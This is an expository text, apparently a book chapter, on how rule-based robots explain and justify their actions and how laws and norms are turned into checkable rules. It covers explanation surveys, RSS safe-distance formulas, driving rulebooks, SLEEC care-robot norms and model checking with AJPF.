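Winikoff ran an online survey to find out whether people were better off with the shorter version. The analysis covered 104 of the 161 responses, after excluding 30 participants who had failed at least one attention check and 27 who had answered the short and long questions about trust inconsistently. Each participant received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none, with about 35 people in each group. They read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. In one scenario, the robot mixes the ingredients by hand. The full explanation lists its goals of making pancake mix and making pancakes, as well as its lack of a mixer, while the contrastive explanation mentions only the lack of a mixer.

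Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. Both differences were statistically significant. (A later passage of the paper swaps the two medians for full explanations, which doesn't affect the ranking.) Participants who read contrastive explanations were also more confident that the robot had done the right thing in two of the six scenarios, and felt they understood it better in one. The result for understanding is weak, because with six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce at least one positive result about a quarter of the time.

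However, neither type of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who had read the full explanation were significantly less confident that the robot had acted correctly than people who had read none. In one, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. In the other, the drone had agreed to guide a rescuer but flew towards a charging station because its battery was low. Yet when all participants compared both versions for each scenario at the end of the survey, they preferred the full explanation in these same two scenarios.

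Winikoff suggests that an explanation that is too long or complex may reduce trust and confidence. The preference for full explanations may instead have come from a badly chosen alternative in the contrastive ones. The contrastive explanation for the pancake was "I did this because I have a spatula." This explains why the robot didn't toss the pancake, but most people probably hadn't thought of tossing it, and the explanation omits that the first side was cooked. The drone's contrastive explanation was odder still, namely that it had moved towards the charging station instead of charging because it wasn't at the station. Winikoff recommends letting users state the alternative themselves.

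### Trust as a measure

An explanation should be judged by whether it helps people trust the robot when trust is warranted, not by whether it raises trust, which a false but soothing explanation could also do. Theodorou and colleagues describe this as calibrated trust, where the user has a mental model of the system, relies on it within its capabilities and is aware of its limits. Their example is a care robot for elderly people. Patients who distrust a working robot may not get their treatment in time, and patients who don't realise that it has malfunctioned may keep using it and put their health at risk.

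None of the survey's six scenarios contains an obvious mistake by the robot. Winikoff describes the systems as trustworthy, and on that assumption more trust was an improvement. But the survey can't show whether contrastive explanations would help people notice a bad decision or reassure them about it. A better test would include some wrong actions and check whether the explanations lowered trust in those cases.

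Lower confidence may also be reasonable, rather than a sign that the explanation failed. In the last two drone scenarios, the full explanation cites a task to guide the rescuer, although the drone had agreed to deliver supplies. A participant who noticed this had good reason for doubt, though the significant drops in confidence occurred in other scenarios.

### Measuring understanding

*Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) instead tests whether people's beliefs about a robot are correct. The robot, R5, is a small tracked machine that searches a space for humans. Its controller has six prioritised drives, including sleeping to save battery, protecting its motors, detecting humans and roaming. A screen shows the drives as a diagram, and each one lights up when the robot activates it. This is close to a live view of the trace, but the researchers chose to hide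 most of the lower levels of the plan.

In the first experiment, 45 people watched a video of the robot, and about half of them could also see the diagram. In the second, 55 adult visitors to a science centre watched the robot itself, with the screen on or off. The participants then described in their own words what the robot was doing and why, and a researcher who didn't know which group they were in scored the answers for accuracy from 0 to 6. The average score was 1.86 without the diagram and 3.39 with it in the first experiment, and 1.89 without it and 3.52 with it in the second. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers later had a robot speak its choice of behaviour, and found an improvement comparable to the visual display's.

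These gains are large for a display that nobody had explained to the viewers, but many viewers still misunderstood what they saw the robot doing. Even some with science or engineering degrees thought the robot was mapping the room or aiming for a spot in a picture. The diagram highlighted the sleep drive whenever the robot stopped and its lights went out, yet only one person in the video experiment identified this as sleep. Wortham and colleagues attribute this to an ambiguous question. After they reworded it for the second experiment, six people answered correctly.

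People were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the video experiment, 68% of those without the diagram and 74% of those with it said they understood the robot's objective. This difference was not significant, even though the descriptions from those with the diagram were far more accurate. Winikoff asked participants only how well they felt they understood the system, so their answers may be weak evidence of what they had learned.

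Another test is whether an explanation helps people decide who is responsible when something goes wrong. *Towards Accountability*, by Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, tested different types of explanation for a self-driving car's behaviour with 101 participants. The type mattered mostly in emergencies and collisions. Winikoff reports that participants who received contrastive explanations did not understand the car significantly better than those who received ordinary "why" explanations, but were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. An explanation can therefore help with one purpose but not another, so the people who design a robot's explanations need to know which purpose they have in mind.

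### When people want an explanation

Even a good explanation is a nuisance to a user who doesn't want one. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* reports a survey about a kitchen robot that does unexpected things. In one scenario, the user asks the robot to load used cups from a nearby table into the dishwasher. The robot goes to the dishwasher first and opens it, because it can't open it while holding anything. The 33 participants rated their surprise in several scenarios like this and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6).

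Participants also rated six kinds of explanation for usefulness from 1 to 5. An explanation that gave only the facts relevant to the surprising action scored highest, at 4.38. Adding an unnecessary action reduced the score to 4.06, and listing the robot's current beliefs at length scored 3.88. Stating only the action or only the high-level goal scored below 1.6. These results support selecting relevant facts from the trace, but they suggest that a robot can also select too little. For example, "I am cleaning the kitchen" tells the person who asked only what they already knew. However, the survey measured preferences, which were a poor guide to the explanations' effects in Winikoff's survey.

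The same paper proposes a simple way to predict surprise. For each action, the robot stores a set of actions that a person would expect to come next, such as going through a door after opening it. If the robot's next action isn't in the set, the robot explains it and then adds it to the set, so it explains each surprising pair of actions only once. This assumes that the person heard the explanation and will remember it. Since people know different things, the robot can keep separate sets for different users.

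### Explanation and justification

A delivery robot in Pittsburgh once stopped on the sloping part of a kerb to wait for the crossing light, as its designers intended. It blocked the ramp, so a student in a wheelchair coming the other way couldn't get off the street. "I am waiting for the light" would have been an accurate explanation, and a contrastive one could have been just as accurate, but neither would have shown that the robot was right to wait there. *Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021) uses the incident to show what happens when a robot has no representation of a norm such as not blocking people's way.

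They distinguish three things people may want to know about a robot's action: what caused it, what purpose it served and which norms affected it. They argue that an explanation that mentions a norm is still a description and doesn't absolve the robot of blame. But it can make an action much easier to judge. For example, a robot with a low battery may stay where it is because a child is blocking the charger. If the explanation left out the child and the norm against risking a collision, a bystander would see only a robot that had failed to recharge.

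Early expert systems showed the same gap between explaining an action and justifying a rule. MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections. When it asked for a fact about the patient, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule that used it. After it reached a conclusion, the doctor could type HOW to see the rules behind it. These commands gave doctors a usable trace, but they could not supply a reason that nobody had written into the rules. Suppose such a program has a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. Its trace would contain the child's age and the rule, but not the fact that tetracycline can permanently stain teeth that are still forming. A doctor treating a seriously ill child needs that fact to decide whether to make an exception.

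Even when a robot explains its decision in fluent English, the explanation may not justify the rule it followed. Scheutz and colleagues describe a robot that refuses to hand over a mug because it belongs to someone named Ravenna and the robot needs her permission. The program generates these reasons directly from the conditions of the rule it used, so they accurately explain its decision. But that rule does not explain why anyone should need permission to use a mug.

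### Storing the reason with the rule

Developers can respond by storing the norm or purpose behind a rule in a form that the program can use. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, do this for a simulated robot that goes shopping for its owner. The owner wants a pair of glasses and a watch, and the robot can afford only one of them. It has two norms, written in temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always" (**G**) and "eventually" (**F**):

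- **G** ¬(leave ∧ holding(*o*) ∧ ¬bought(*o*)): never leave the shop holding an object *o* that you haven't bought.
- **F** (leave ∧ holding(*o*)): leave the shop holding every object *o*.

Unlike the warehouse robot's condition-action rules, these norms describe what should be true of the whole shopping trip. The program searches for a sequence of actions that violates them as little as possible, counting one violation for each object for which a norm is broken. The norm against stealing has the higher priority, so no number of missing purchases can outweigh a single theft. The robot buys the glasses and leaves without the watch, which violates the second norm once.

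When the owner asks why the robot didn't leave with everything, the program constructs an alternative in which the robot picks up both items, pays for the watch and leaves. The program then compares the violations in the two cases. The alternative satisfies the second norm but violates the first once, for the unpaid glasses. The robot therefore replies that it could have taken everything but would have broken more important rules. If the owner asks how that would have been worse, the robot names the theft and the missing watch and says that the theft is worse.

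The program also handles cases where there is no such reason. If the owner asks why the robot didn't buy everything, it replies that this was impossible. If the owner asks why it bought the glasses, the comparison is a tie, because buying only the watch would also have violated the second norm once. The robot then says that it could have avoided buying the glasses without breaking more important rules, and doesn't invent a reason for preferring them. Kasenberg and colleagues report that, in a test with human judges, their explanations did better than simpler variants on intelligibility, understanding of the robot and trust in its ability to follow norms.

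In this program the norms determine the robot's choice, so the robot can cite them as causes of what it did. If the warehouse company merely attached a sentence to R2, such as "slowing down gives people time to move away", the sentence would have no effect on the controller's choices. It might still correctly explain why an engineer wrote the rule, and the requirement links could support it, but the robot would repeat it even if it were out of date or untrue. Arnold and colleagues warn that a robot's claim to be "just trying to help" becomes manipulative if no norm of helping actually guides its behaviour.

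Even citing a norm that does guide the behaviour answers only one more question. The shopping robot can say that stealing is worse than coming home without the watch, but only because a programmer gave one norm priority 1 and the other priority 0. Similarly, a stored purpose for R2 would show that the rule was meant to protect people on foot. After the crate slid off, an engineer could see that this purpose didn't mention the load, but would have to ask the people who approved the rule whether they had considered it.

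## Turning laws and standards into rules a robot can follow

People write laws and standards for other people, and expect them to know roughly what "safe" or "reasonable" means in a given situation. A rule-based controller can only check guards against its beliefs, so somebody has to turn a written norm into a condition that software can test before the robot can comply with it. If they get the condition wrong, the robot can follow its rule every time and still break the law.

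### A formula for "keep a safe distance"

Drivers have to keep a safe distance from the car in front, and mostly judge for themselves how far that is. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives a formula for that distance. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the principle in tort law that people must take reasonable care when they do something that could harm others. The model is based on five common-sense rules: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take right of way that others haven't given, be careful where you can't see far, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

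For the first rule, they considered a bad but plausible case. The front car brakes hard. The rear car takes a moment to respond, may be speeding up during that moment, and then brakes less hard than the front car. The gap is safe if the rear car still stops in time. If the rear car's speed is v₁ and the front car's is v₂, the smallest safe gap is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its highest acceleration during that time, b is the least braking it then applies, and B is the hardest braking the model allows for in the front car. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's.

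Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The gap is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 m. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers:

| Assumption changed | Safe gap |
| --- | --- |
| None | 40 m |
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 22 m |
| The rear car takes 1.5 s to respond | 73 m |
| The front car could stop instantly | 65 m |

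The formula is ordinary physics, but choosing the numbers that go into it takes judgement. Changing one of them can make the difference between a car following at 25 m being safe and being much too close. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulation should fix these values, and they would allow different ones for robots and human drivers, and for wet or icy roads. A higher B covers more of what real drivers do but makes the car more defensive, and traffic could not flow normally if cars had to assume that every car ahead might stop instantly. An inspector can read the values in the rule and dispute them, whoever chose them.

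The formula gives the controller a guard, "the gap is smaller than d". When the guard becomes true, the car may accelerate at no more than a during its response time, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it must not start. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car obeying this rule never hits the car in front, provided that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a formal verification of the model.

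Even the idea that the rear car is to blame for a rear-end collision needed an exception. If two cars are slowly climbing a hill and the front one rolls back into the other, it is common sense that the front car is to blame, so RSS has a separate definition for cars moving towards each other.

### Traffic rules in temporal logic

The safe-distance guard concerns a single moment, but many traffic rules concern the order of events or how long something lasts. Researchers often write these in temporal logic, the notation in which the shopping robot's norms used **G** for "always" and **F** for "eventually". Another operator, **U**, means "until". An engineer could use it to write a rule for red lights:

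**G** (red → (¬enter **U** green)): whenever the light is red, don't enter the junction until it is green.

In standard temporal logic, "p until q" requires p to hold until q happens, and also requires q to happen eventually. Using it to translate "wait until the light turns green" therefore introduces an error that is easy to miss. If the light broke and stayed red for good, a car that waited correctly would violate the rule. An engineer who notices the problem can avoid it by using a weaker version of "until" that doesn't require q to happen.

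In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll wrote rules for dual carriageways in linear temporal logic and evaluated them on a public dataset. That logic can express the order of events but not how long they last, so *TR2MTL* (2024) recommends metric or signal temporal logic for rules with time limits. For example, when another car cuts in, the gap may become unsafe at once through no fault of the driver behind. The formula **G** (cut-in → **F**[0, 3 s] safe gap) would give that driver three seconds to restore it, though the choice of three seconds is again somebody's judgement. Earlier researchers had formalised selected traffic rules by hand, whereas *TR2MTL* uses a language model to draft the formulas, and a person still has to catch mistakes like the one about the red light.

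Traffic rules also refer to places, such as a lane or a junction. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes translating each rule into a diagram and then into a timed automaton (a state machine with clocks), so that one model covers both space and time. Running several automata together could reveal conflicting rules.

### Ranking the rules

A self-driving car sometimes can't obey every rule at once. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method, developed for nuTonomy's cars, that handles these conflicts by ranking the rules. In a rulebook, each rule is a function that gives every outcome a score of zero for full compliance and a higher number for a worse violation. A speed-limit rule might score the time spent above 45 km/h, so that a car that has to speed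 does so as briefly as possible. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less.

A rulebook may leave two rules unranked relative to each other. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example.

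Consider a car that meets an obstacle on a road with a solid line. If it is going too fast to stop, the rule against collisions outranks the rule against crossing the line, and the car crosses, assuming that nobody is in the other lane. The case is harder when the car has time to stop. Censi and colleagues compare several paths, including these three:

| Path | Blocked? | Crosses the lane boundary? | Too close to the obstacle? |
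| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay behind the obstacle | yes | no | yes |
| Squeeze past within the lane | no | no | yes |
| Go round it | no | yes | no |

If getting past the obstacle ranks highest and keeping in lane comes next, the car squeezes past within its lane. If keeping clear of the obstacle outranks keeping in lane, the car leaves the lane to go round. If nobody has ranked those two rules, both paths are acceptable and whoever programs the planner chooses between them. When the obstacle fills the lane, the car cannot squeeze past, so it either goes round or waits until the obstacle is gone.

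A ranking may still be a poor translation of the law. For example, a local law might forbid crossing a solid line except to pass a stationary vehicle when the road ahead is clear. A rulebook that ranks getting past above keeping in lane might send the car round a queue at a red light. Even when the car passes lawfully, that rulebook would record a violation of the line rule for the sake of a more important one, while a rulebook that included the law's exception would record no violation. An inspector who counted infractions would then get different totals for identical driving.

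Rankings can also contain choices that many people would dispute. In one of Censi and colleagues' experiments, the planner suddenly registered two vehicles about 12 m ahead, one in each lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it was bound to hit one of them. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to slow down. When collisions that would be the car's own fault ranked higher, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was on the wrong side of the road, presumably at a higher speed. Anyone who reads the second rulebook can see that it ranks avoiding blame above making the collision less severe.

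Censi and colleagues conclude that national or global regulations, written after public debate, should set the priorities on safety and liability, rather than engineers. Their production rulebook had about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, even those about not scaring farm animals, would take about 200.

### Rules with "unless"

Norms about privacy or dignity are harder to express as distances and speeds. In the SLEEC approach, lawyers, ethicists, users and engineers work together to write rules for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The group starts with a principle, such as autonomy, and chooses a concrete "proxy" for it, such as the user's assent. It then matches the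 proxy to something the robot can detect, in this case by voice recognition, and writes a rule in a restricted form of English.

Their example is a mobile robot with an arm that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Three of its rules are:

- **Meals:** when it is mealtime, tell the user within 10 minutes, unless the user is occupied, in which case remind them later.
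- **Smoke:** when the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- **Falls:** when a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person doesn't assent, in which case don't call for 4 minutes.

Each rule seems sensible, but the last two can conflict. If the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds thirty seconds later, the robot must call within two minutes but must not call for another three and a half. The fall rule also fails when the user is unconscious and most needs the call, because it forbids calling without the user's assent.

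Calinescu and colleagues repair both faults by shortening the ban to one minute and applying it only if the user is responsive. The robot therefore needs a new ability to check for responsiveness, for instance by asking "Are you okay?" and using a neural network to detect a reply. With the shorter ban, the robot may now call for help a minute after any user refuses it, although only a fire required the change. The researchers don't discuss this drawback. An exception for smoke would have kept the longer ban for ordinary falls. When a tool finds such a conflict, people have to decide which norm to relax.

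Exceptions can have exceptions. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a care robot that opens the curtains when asked unless the user is undressed, but opens them anyway if the user is highly distressed. Earlier formalisations treated "unless" as "or", which causes logical inconsistencies when a rule has several exceptions. In the SLEEC language that Calinescu and colleagues use, the outermost exception that is true determines the response, so the user's distress takes priority over their being undressed.

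### What the checking tools found

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) tested a tool called LEGOS-SLEEC on nine systems, including the home robot, a robot that dresses people and a driver-monitoring system. The tool translates the rules into logic and searches for a sequence of events that satisfies all of them. To find gaps, it adds something that should never happen and checks whether the rules allow it. To find rules that are too strict, it adds something the robot must be able to do and checks whether the rules prevent it. For example, one rule might require the robot to call support within 10 minutes of a fall, and another might require it to leave within 15 minutes of the call. Together, they make the robot leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so they are too strict if it should stay with the patient for half an hour.

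Eight people, among them a lawyer, an ethicist and a psychologist, wrote 233 rules for the nine systems and reviewed them by hand. The tool then found these problems, taking less than a minute per system:

| Problem | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Rule that conflicts with others whenever it applies | 0 |
| Rule that conflicts with others in some situations | 20 |
| Redundant rule | 8 |
| Purpose of the system that the rules made impossible | 2 |
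| Unwanted behaviour that the rules allowed | 38 |

The group dismissed six further gaps as false alarms. Each of the 20 conflicts involved only two or three rules and arose in narrow circumstances, which helps explain why careful people had missed them. To fix the problems, the group added 52 rules, refined 20, merged 6 and deleted 9. It also had to define 15 new events or measurements, some of which might need new sensors or software.

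These results are good evidence that manual review isn't enough, though the eight people were also co-authors of the study. The search for conflicts was incomplete, and the tool could find a gap only if somebody had first described the unwanted behaviour. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower total of 40 problems for what appear to be the same 233 rules.

Kolyakov and colleagues also improved the tool's reports, which used to list every measurement at every moment of a conflict. The new reports list only the measurements that matter to the conflicting rules, which removes more than 80% of the values. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer all resolved problems faster with the new version. This is only a first indication, because just four people took part and the two versions were tested on different cases. Other recent work addresses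 the steps before and after the check. Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, start from human values and derive SLEEC rules for a network of medical sensors. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to help people understand and resolve the conflicts.

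### Vague terms

Lawyers may object that terms such as "reasonable care" are deliberately vague so that a court can consider circumstances the legislature never imagined, which a fixed number wouldn't allow. Engineers face the same difficulty. According to *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024), what is obviously reasonable to people in a given situation is very difficult to write down as requirements.

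Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the duty of care is open to interpretation, and that its meaning changes over time and becomes clearer through court decisions. They propose choosing one interpretation openly and having regulators agree to its numbers. This is reasonable, since a self-driving car will keep some distance whether or not anyone has written it down. But until a legislature or regulator adopts the formula, a car that obeys it complies with RSS but not necessarily with the law, and a court could still find that 22 m was careless on an icy road.

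Proxies have a similar weakness. A robot may hear "no" and record that the user didn't assent, when the user was confused or answering somebody else. Calinescu and colleagues add that consent is an ongoing process that people may renew over days or weeks, while a robot updates its beliefs several times a second. Somebody has to decide how long a "yes" lasts, possibly without guidance from the law.

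### Unforeseen exceptions and conflicting norms

No list of exceptions is ever complete. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing, who wrote in 1950 that nobody could produce a set of rules for what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. They admit it is hard to tell when a SLEEC rule set has enough exceptions, and call for formal criteria for deciding this.

Rulebooks score violations by degree and never rule out every path, so the car can always pick the least bad of the paths it has considered, even in circumstances nobody foresaw. That path may still be a bad one. If no rule mentions flooded roads, a path through deep water scores as well as a dry one. An engineer who reads the trace afterwards can at least see that the rule was missing and add it.

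When norms conflict, people can agree on a ranking or write an exception, but one ranking may not suit every setting. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving software, presents its rankings only as baselines because different driving situations call for different priorities. If the people involved can't agree, Calinescu and colleagues consider cancelling the robot a proper outcome, though a company that has already spent money on it may be less willing to accept that.

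### When the law changes

Legislatures amend laws, so a rule that translated the law correctly last year may be wrong now. Documented links from norm to rule are most useful when this happens. Suppose a regulator tells carmakers to assume that their cars brake at 6 m/s² or more, then later lowers the figure to 4. Engineers can follow the links from the regulation to the parameter b, then to every rule that uses b and to the tests for those rules. They change b, which increases the gap at 20 m/s from 22 m to 40 m, and run the tests. They then issue a new version of the rule set, and the logs record its version number from then on.

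The update is easier if the rules are separate from the rest of the software. Calinescu and colleagues point out that developers can then revise a robot's rules on consent or emergency calls without fully retraining the robot. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a nuclear inspection robot whose designers put the safety logic in one place, partly to make requirements easier to trace.

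Adding a rule to a rulebook is riskier than changing a number in an existing rule. Censi and colleagues call adding a rule "potentially destructive" because it can change which outcomes the existing rules prefer. Only a rule ranked below all the others is sure to leave those preferences intact, and a new legal duty will rarely belong at the bottom. They suggest a shared base rulebook that developers adapt to each jurisdiction, which would at least limit how much developers have to review.

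Deleting a redundant rule can leave a requirement unenforced if another rule changes later. In one of the LEGOS-SLEEC examples, a robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request. Two other rules require it to signal on request and open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal, so the 30-minute rule is redundant. If somebody deletes it and a later amendment changes the 20 minutes to 40, nothing enforces the 30-minute limit. Traceability links can prevent this if, when engineers delete the rule, they redirect the link from the 30-minute requirement to the two remaining rules.

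Links help less when a duty is entirely new, because there is no rule yet to link to. A court can also change what "reasonable care" requires without the statute being amended, and then somebody has to notice the judgment and work out which numbers it affects.

A link may also lead to a rule that tests nothing. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 driving rules, many with precise thresholds, such as a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s². But it states that its rules on turn signals and lane selection are placeholders that the car can never violate. If a company linked the law on signalling to such a rule, its documents would look complete and its car would always pass the check, even if it never signalled.

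## Proving that a rule set meets its specification

A documented link from a requirement to a rule doesn't guarantee that the robot will meet the requirement. The rule may be correct and still be overridden by a higher-priority rule in a situation that nobody considered. With explicit rules, engineers can look for such situations before the robot moves. They write a specification, a precise statement of what the controller must always or never do, and check that it holds for every combination of beliefs that the rules can distinguish.

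### Checking the warehouse rules

The distance from the warehouse robot to the nearest person can take any value, but the rules compare it with only two numbers, 0.5 m and 2 m. The controller makes the same choice for a person at 1.6 m as for one at 1.7 m, so an engineer needs to consider only three distance bands. The battery is either under 15% or not, and the robot either has an order or doesn't. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 belief states:

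| Nearest person | Battery | Order | Number of states | Selected rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| under 0.5 m | either | either | 4 | R1, stop |
| 0.5 m to just under 2 m | either | either | 4 | R2, slow down |
| 2 m or more, or nobody | under 15% | either | 2 | R3, go to the charger |
| 2 m or more, or nobody | 15% or more | yes | 1 | R4, go to the shelf |
| 2 m or more, or nobody | 15% or more | no | 1 | R5, wait |

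Suppose the specification requires the robot to stop whenever it believes a person is nearer than 0.5 m. The controller selects R1 in all four states where that belief is true, so it always meets the requirement. Weeks of test driving couldn't establish this, because the testers might never see somebody step in front of a robot with a low battery and no order.

### The robot that never charges

The company might also require a robot with a low battery to eventually head for the charger. In the notation used earlier for traffic rules, this is **G** (battery low → **F** heading for charger).

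The 12 states aren't enough to check this requirement. Since R2 sets only a speed, the engineer has to add the robot's current path to the state. The path has three possible values (none, to the shelf, to the charger), which makes at most 36 states. The engineer must also consider every order in which the robot could pass through them.

Model checking automates this work. A program explores every sequence of states that the controller could go through, and if a sequence breaks the specification, it reports that sequence as a counterexample. Here it would find one quickly:

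| Cycle | Nearest person | Battery | Order | Selected rule | Path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | nobody | 15% or more | yes | R4 | to the shelf |
| 2 | 1.6 m | 15% or more | yes | R2 | to the shelf |
| 3 | 1.6 m | under 15% | yes | R2 | to the shelf |
| 4 onwards | 1.6 m | under 15% | yes | R2 | to the shelf |

As long as somebody is between 0.5 m and 2 m away, R2 outranks R3 and the robot never heads for the charger. It creeps to the shelf and stands there until the battery is flat. Different people passing through that range can keep R2 active, so a shelf beside a busy packing station would be enough to cause this.

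No single trace would reveal this fault, because every entry shows the controller applying its rules correctly, and the person might be about to walk away at any point in the log. The robot in the earlier log entry would have reached the charger only because R3 had set its path before anyone came near.

Choosing the destination and the speed separately is a better repair than moving R3 above R2. R3, R4 and R5 choose where the robot goes, while R1 and R2 limit its speed. With a low battery and a person 1.6 m away, the robot then heads for the charger at 0.3 m/s. If R3 were moved above R2 instead, the robot would drive past that person at normal speed, and an engineer who checked the 12 states again would find this fault in two of them. Separating the two choices also fixes a fault that the charging requirement doesn't cover. R2 had outranked R4 as well, so an idle robot with somebody nearby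 would never have left to collect an order.

A model checker would still find a counterexample in which somebody stands within 0.5 m of the robot forever and R1 keeps it stationary. The robot should not drive in that situation, so the engineer can leave R1 as it is and add an assumption to the specification that nobody stays that close forever. The proof also needs the assumption that a low battery reading stays low until the robot charges. Otherwise the checker can construct a sequence in which the battery reads low only while somebody is blocking the robot. A low reading can rise without charging, since a gauge that estimates charge from voltage can read slightly higher when the motors stop.

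With both assumptions, the repaired rules meet the requirement, and the company knows what it has to ensure about its building and its battery gauge.

### Checking agent programs

Engineers often apply model checking to a simplified model of their software, which may differ from the software. For BDI agents, they can use Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which works with languages such as Gwendolen. Luckcuck and colleagues point out in their proposal for the nuclear rover that AJPF checks the code the agent will run in operation, and that it doesn't slow the agent down because it runs offline.

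*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) explains the method. The engineers list every belief that could reach the agent from outside, then run the agent in a test environment that supplies a random selection of these beliefs each time the agent acts. AJPF runs on a modified Java virtual machine (the software that executes Java programs), which can return to an earlier point in an execution. At each random choice, AJPF tries one option, follows the program until it ends or reaches a state already examined, then goes back and tries the next.

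The test environment includes almost no assumptions about how the world behaves. The agent may even receive contradictory information, such as a report that a driver is braking and accelerating at once. To write specifications, engineers combine "always" and "eventually" with operators for what the agent believes, intends and does. For example, **G** (accelerate → **B** safe) requires that whenever the agent accelerates, it believes that it is safe.

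Dennis and colleagues applied the method to three kinds of program. One controlled a rescue robot searching a 3-by-3 grid for a trapped person. They proved that if the robot believes it can leave, it also believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. They also proved that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it will eventually believe that it has visited every square.

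Another program controlled satellites flying in formation in low Earth orbit. Each satellite has thrusters on three axes and can switch to a second fuel line if one breaks. The researchers gave times for these checks, which they ran on a laptop:

| Program | What the agent will always or eventually do | States | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One satellite, no failures | believe that it is holding its position, if planning and carrying out the plan succeed | 33 | 10 s |
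| One satellite, one thruster may break | the same, if the satellite can also repair the thruster | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| One satellite, any thruster may break | believe that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken, if planning succeeds | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| Lead satellite | never believe that it has given two satellites the same position | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
| Lead satellite, changing formation | believe that a square formation has become a line, if all the satellites respond | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

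The satellite program is the most persuasive case because its developers hadn't written it with verification in mind and had already tested it in simulation and on physical hardware. They had also used a "gremlin" program to insert faults. Model checking still found situations that the agent couldn't handle. In one, a report of a broken thruster arrived after the satellite had abandoned its manoeuvre. In another, a repaired thruster broke again. The researchers added plans for these cases.

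The third program was a cruise control that tries to drive at the speed limit and, in a version for several lanes, follows the UK rule of overtaking on the right. Other researchers had already proved that cars would not collide if they kept a certain distance. Dennis and colleagues therefore had to show only that the agent's extra goals never stopped it from keeping that distance. They proved that it accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe, and changes lane only when it believes doing so is safe. The proof assumes that the software outside the agent calculates the safe distance correctly.

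### Errors in the specification

A model checker proves the formula it receives, which may not express what the engineers meant. For example, another property of the lead satellite is described as never believing it has assigned one satellite to two positions. But the formula printed in the paper rules out only a satellite assigned to the left, middle and right positions all at once, so it would allow one assigned to both left and middle.

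Even a formula that matches its description can express a bad criterion. In *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017) used AJPF to check a simulated taxi that sometimes can't avoid a collision. They proved that in those cases it always chooses an obstacle that would do little damage to the vehicle, if there is one, and otherwise prefers moderate damage to high. The simulated obstacles were static and differed only in how much damage they would do. On a real street, a pedestrian would usually damage a car less than a wall would, so a taxi could hit the pedestrian and still satisfy the property.

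### The proof of the ethical robot

Bremner and colleagues checked whether the decision module of their ethical robot followed its version of Asimov's laws. One property requires that the module select task 1 only if task 1 doesn't put the human in significant danger or task 2 would put them in greater danger. With two tasks to choose from, the model had 1,192 states, and AJPF took 43 to 52 seconds to prove each of the three properties.

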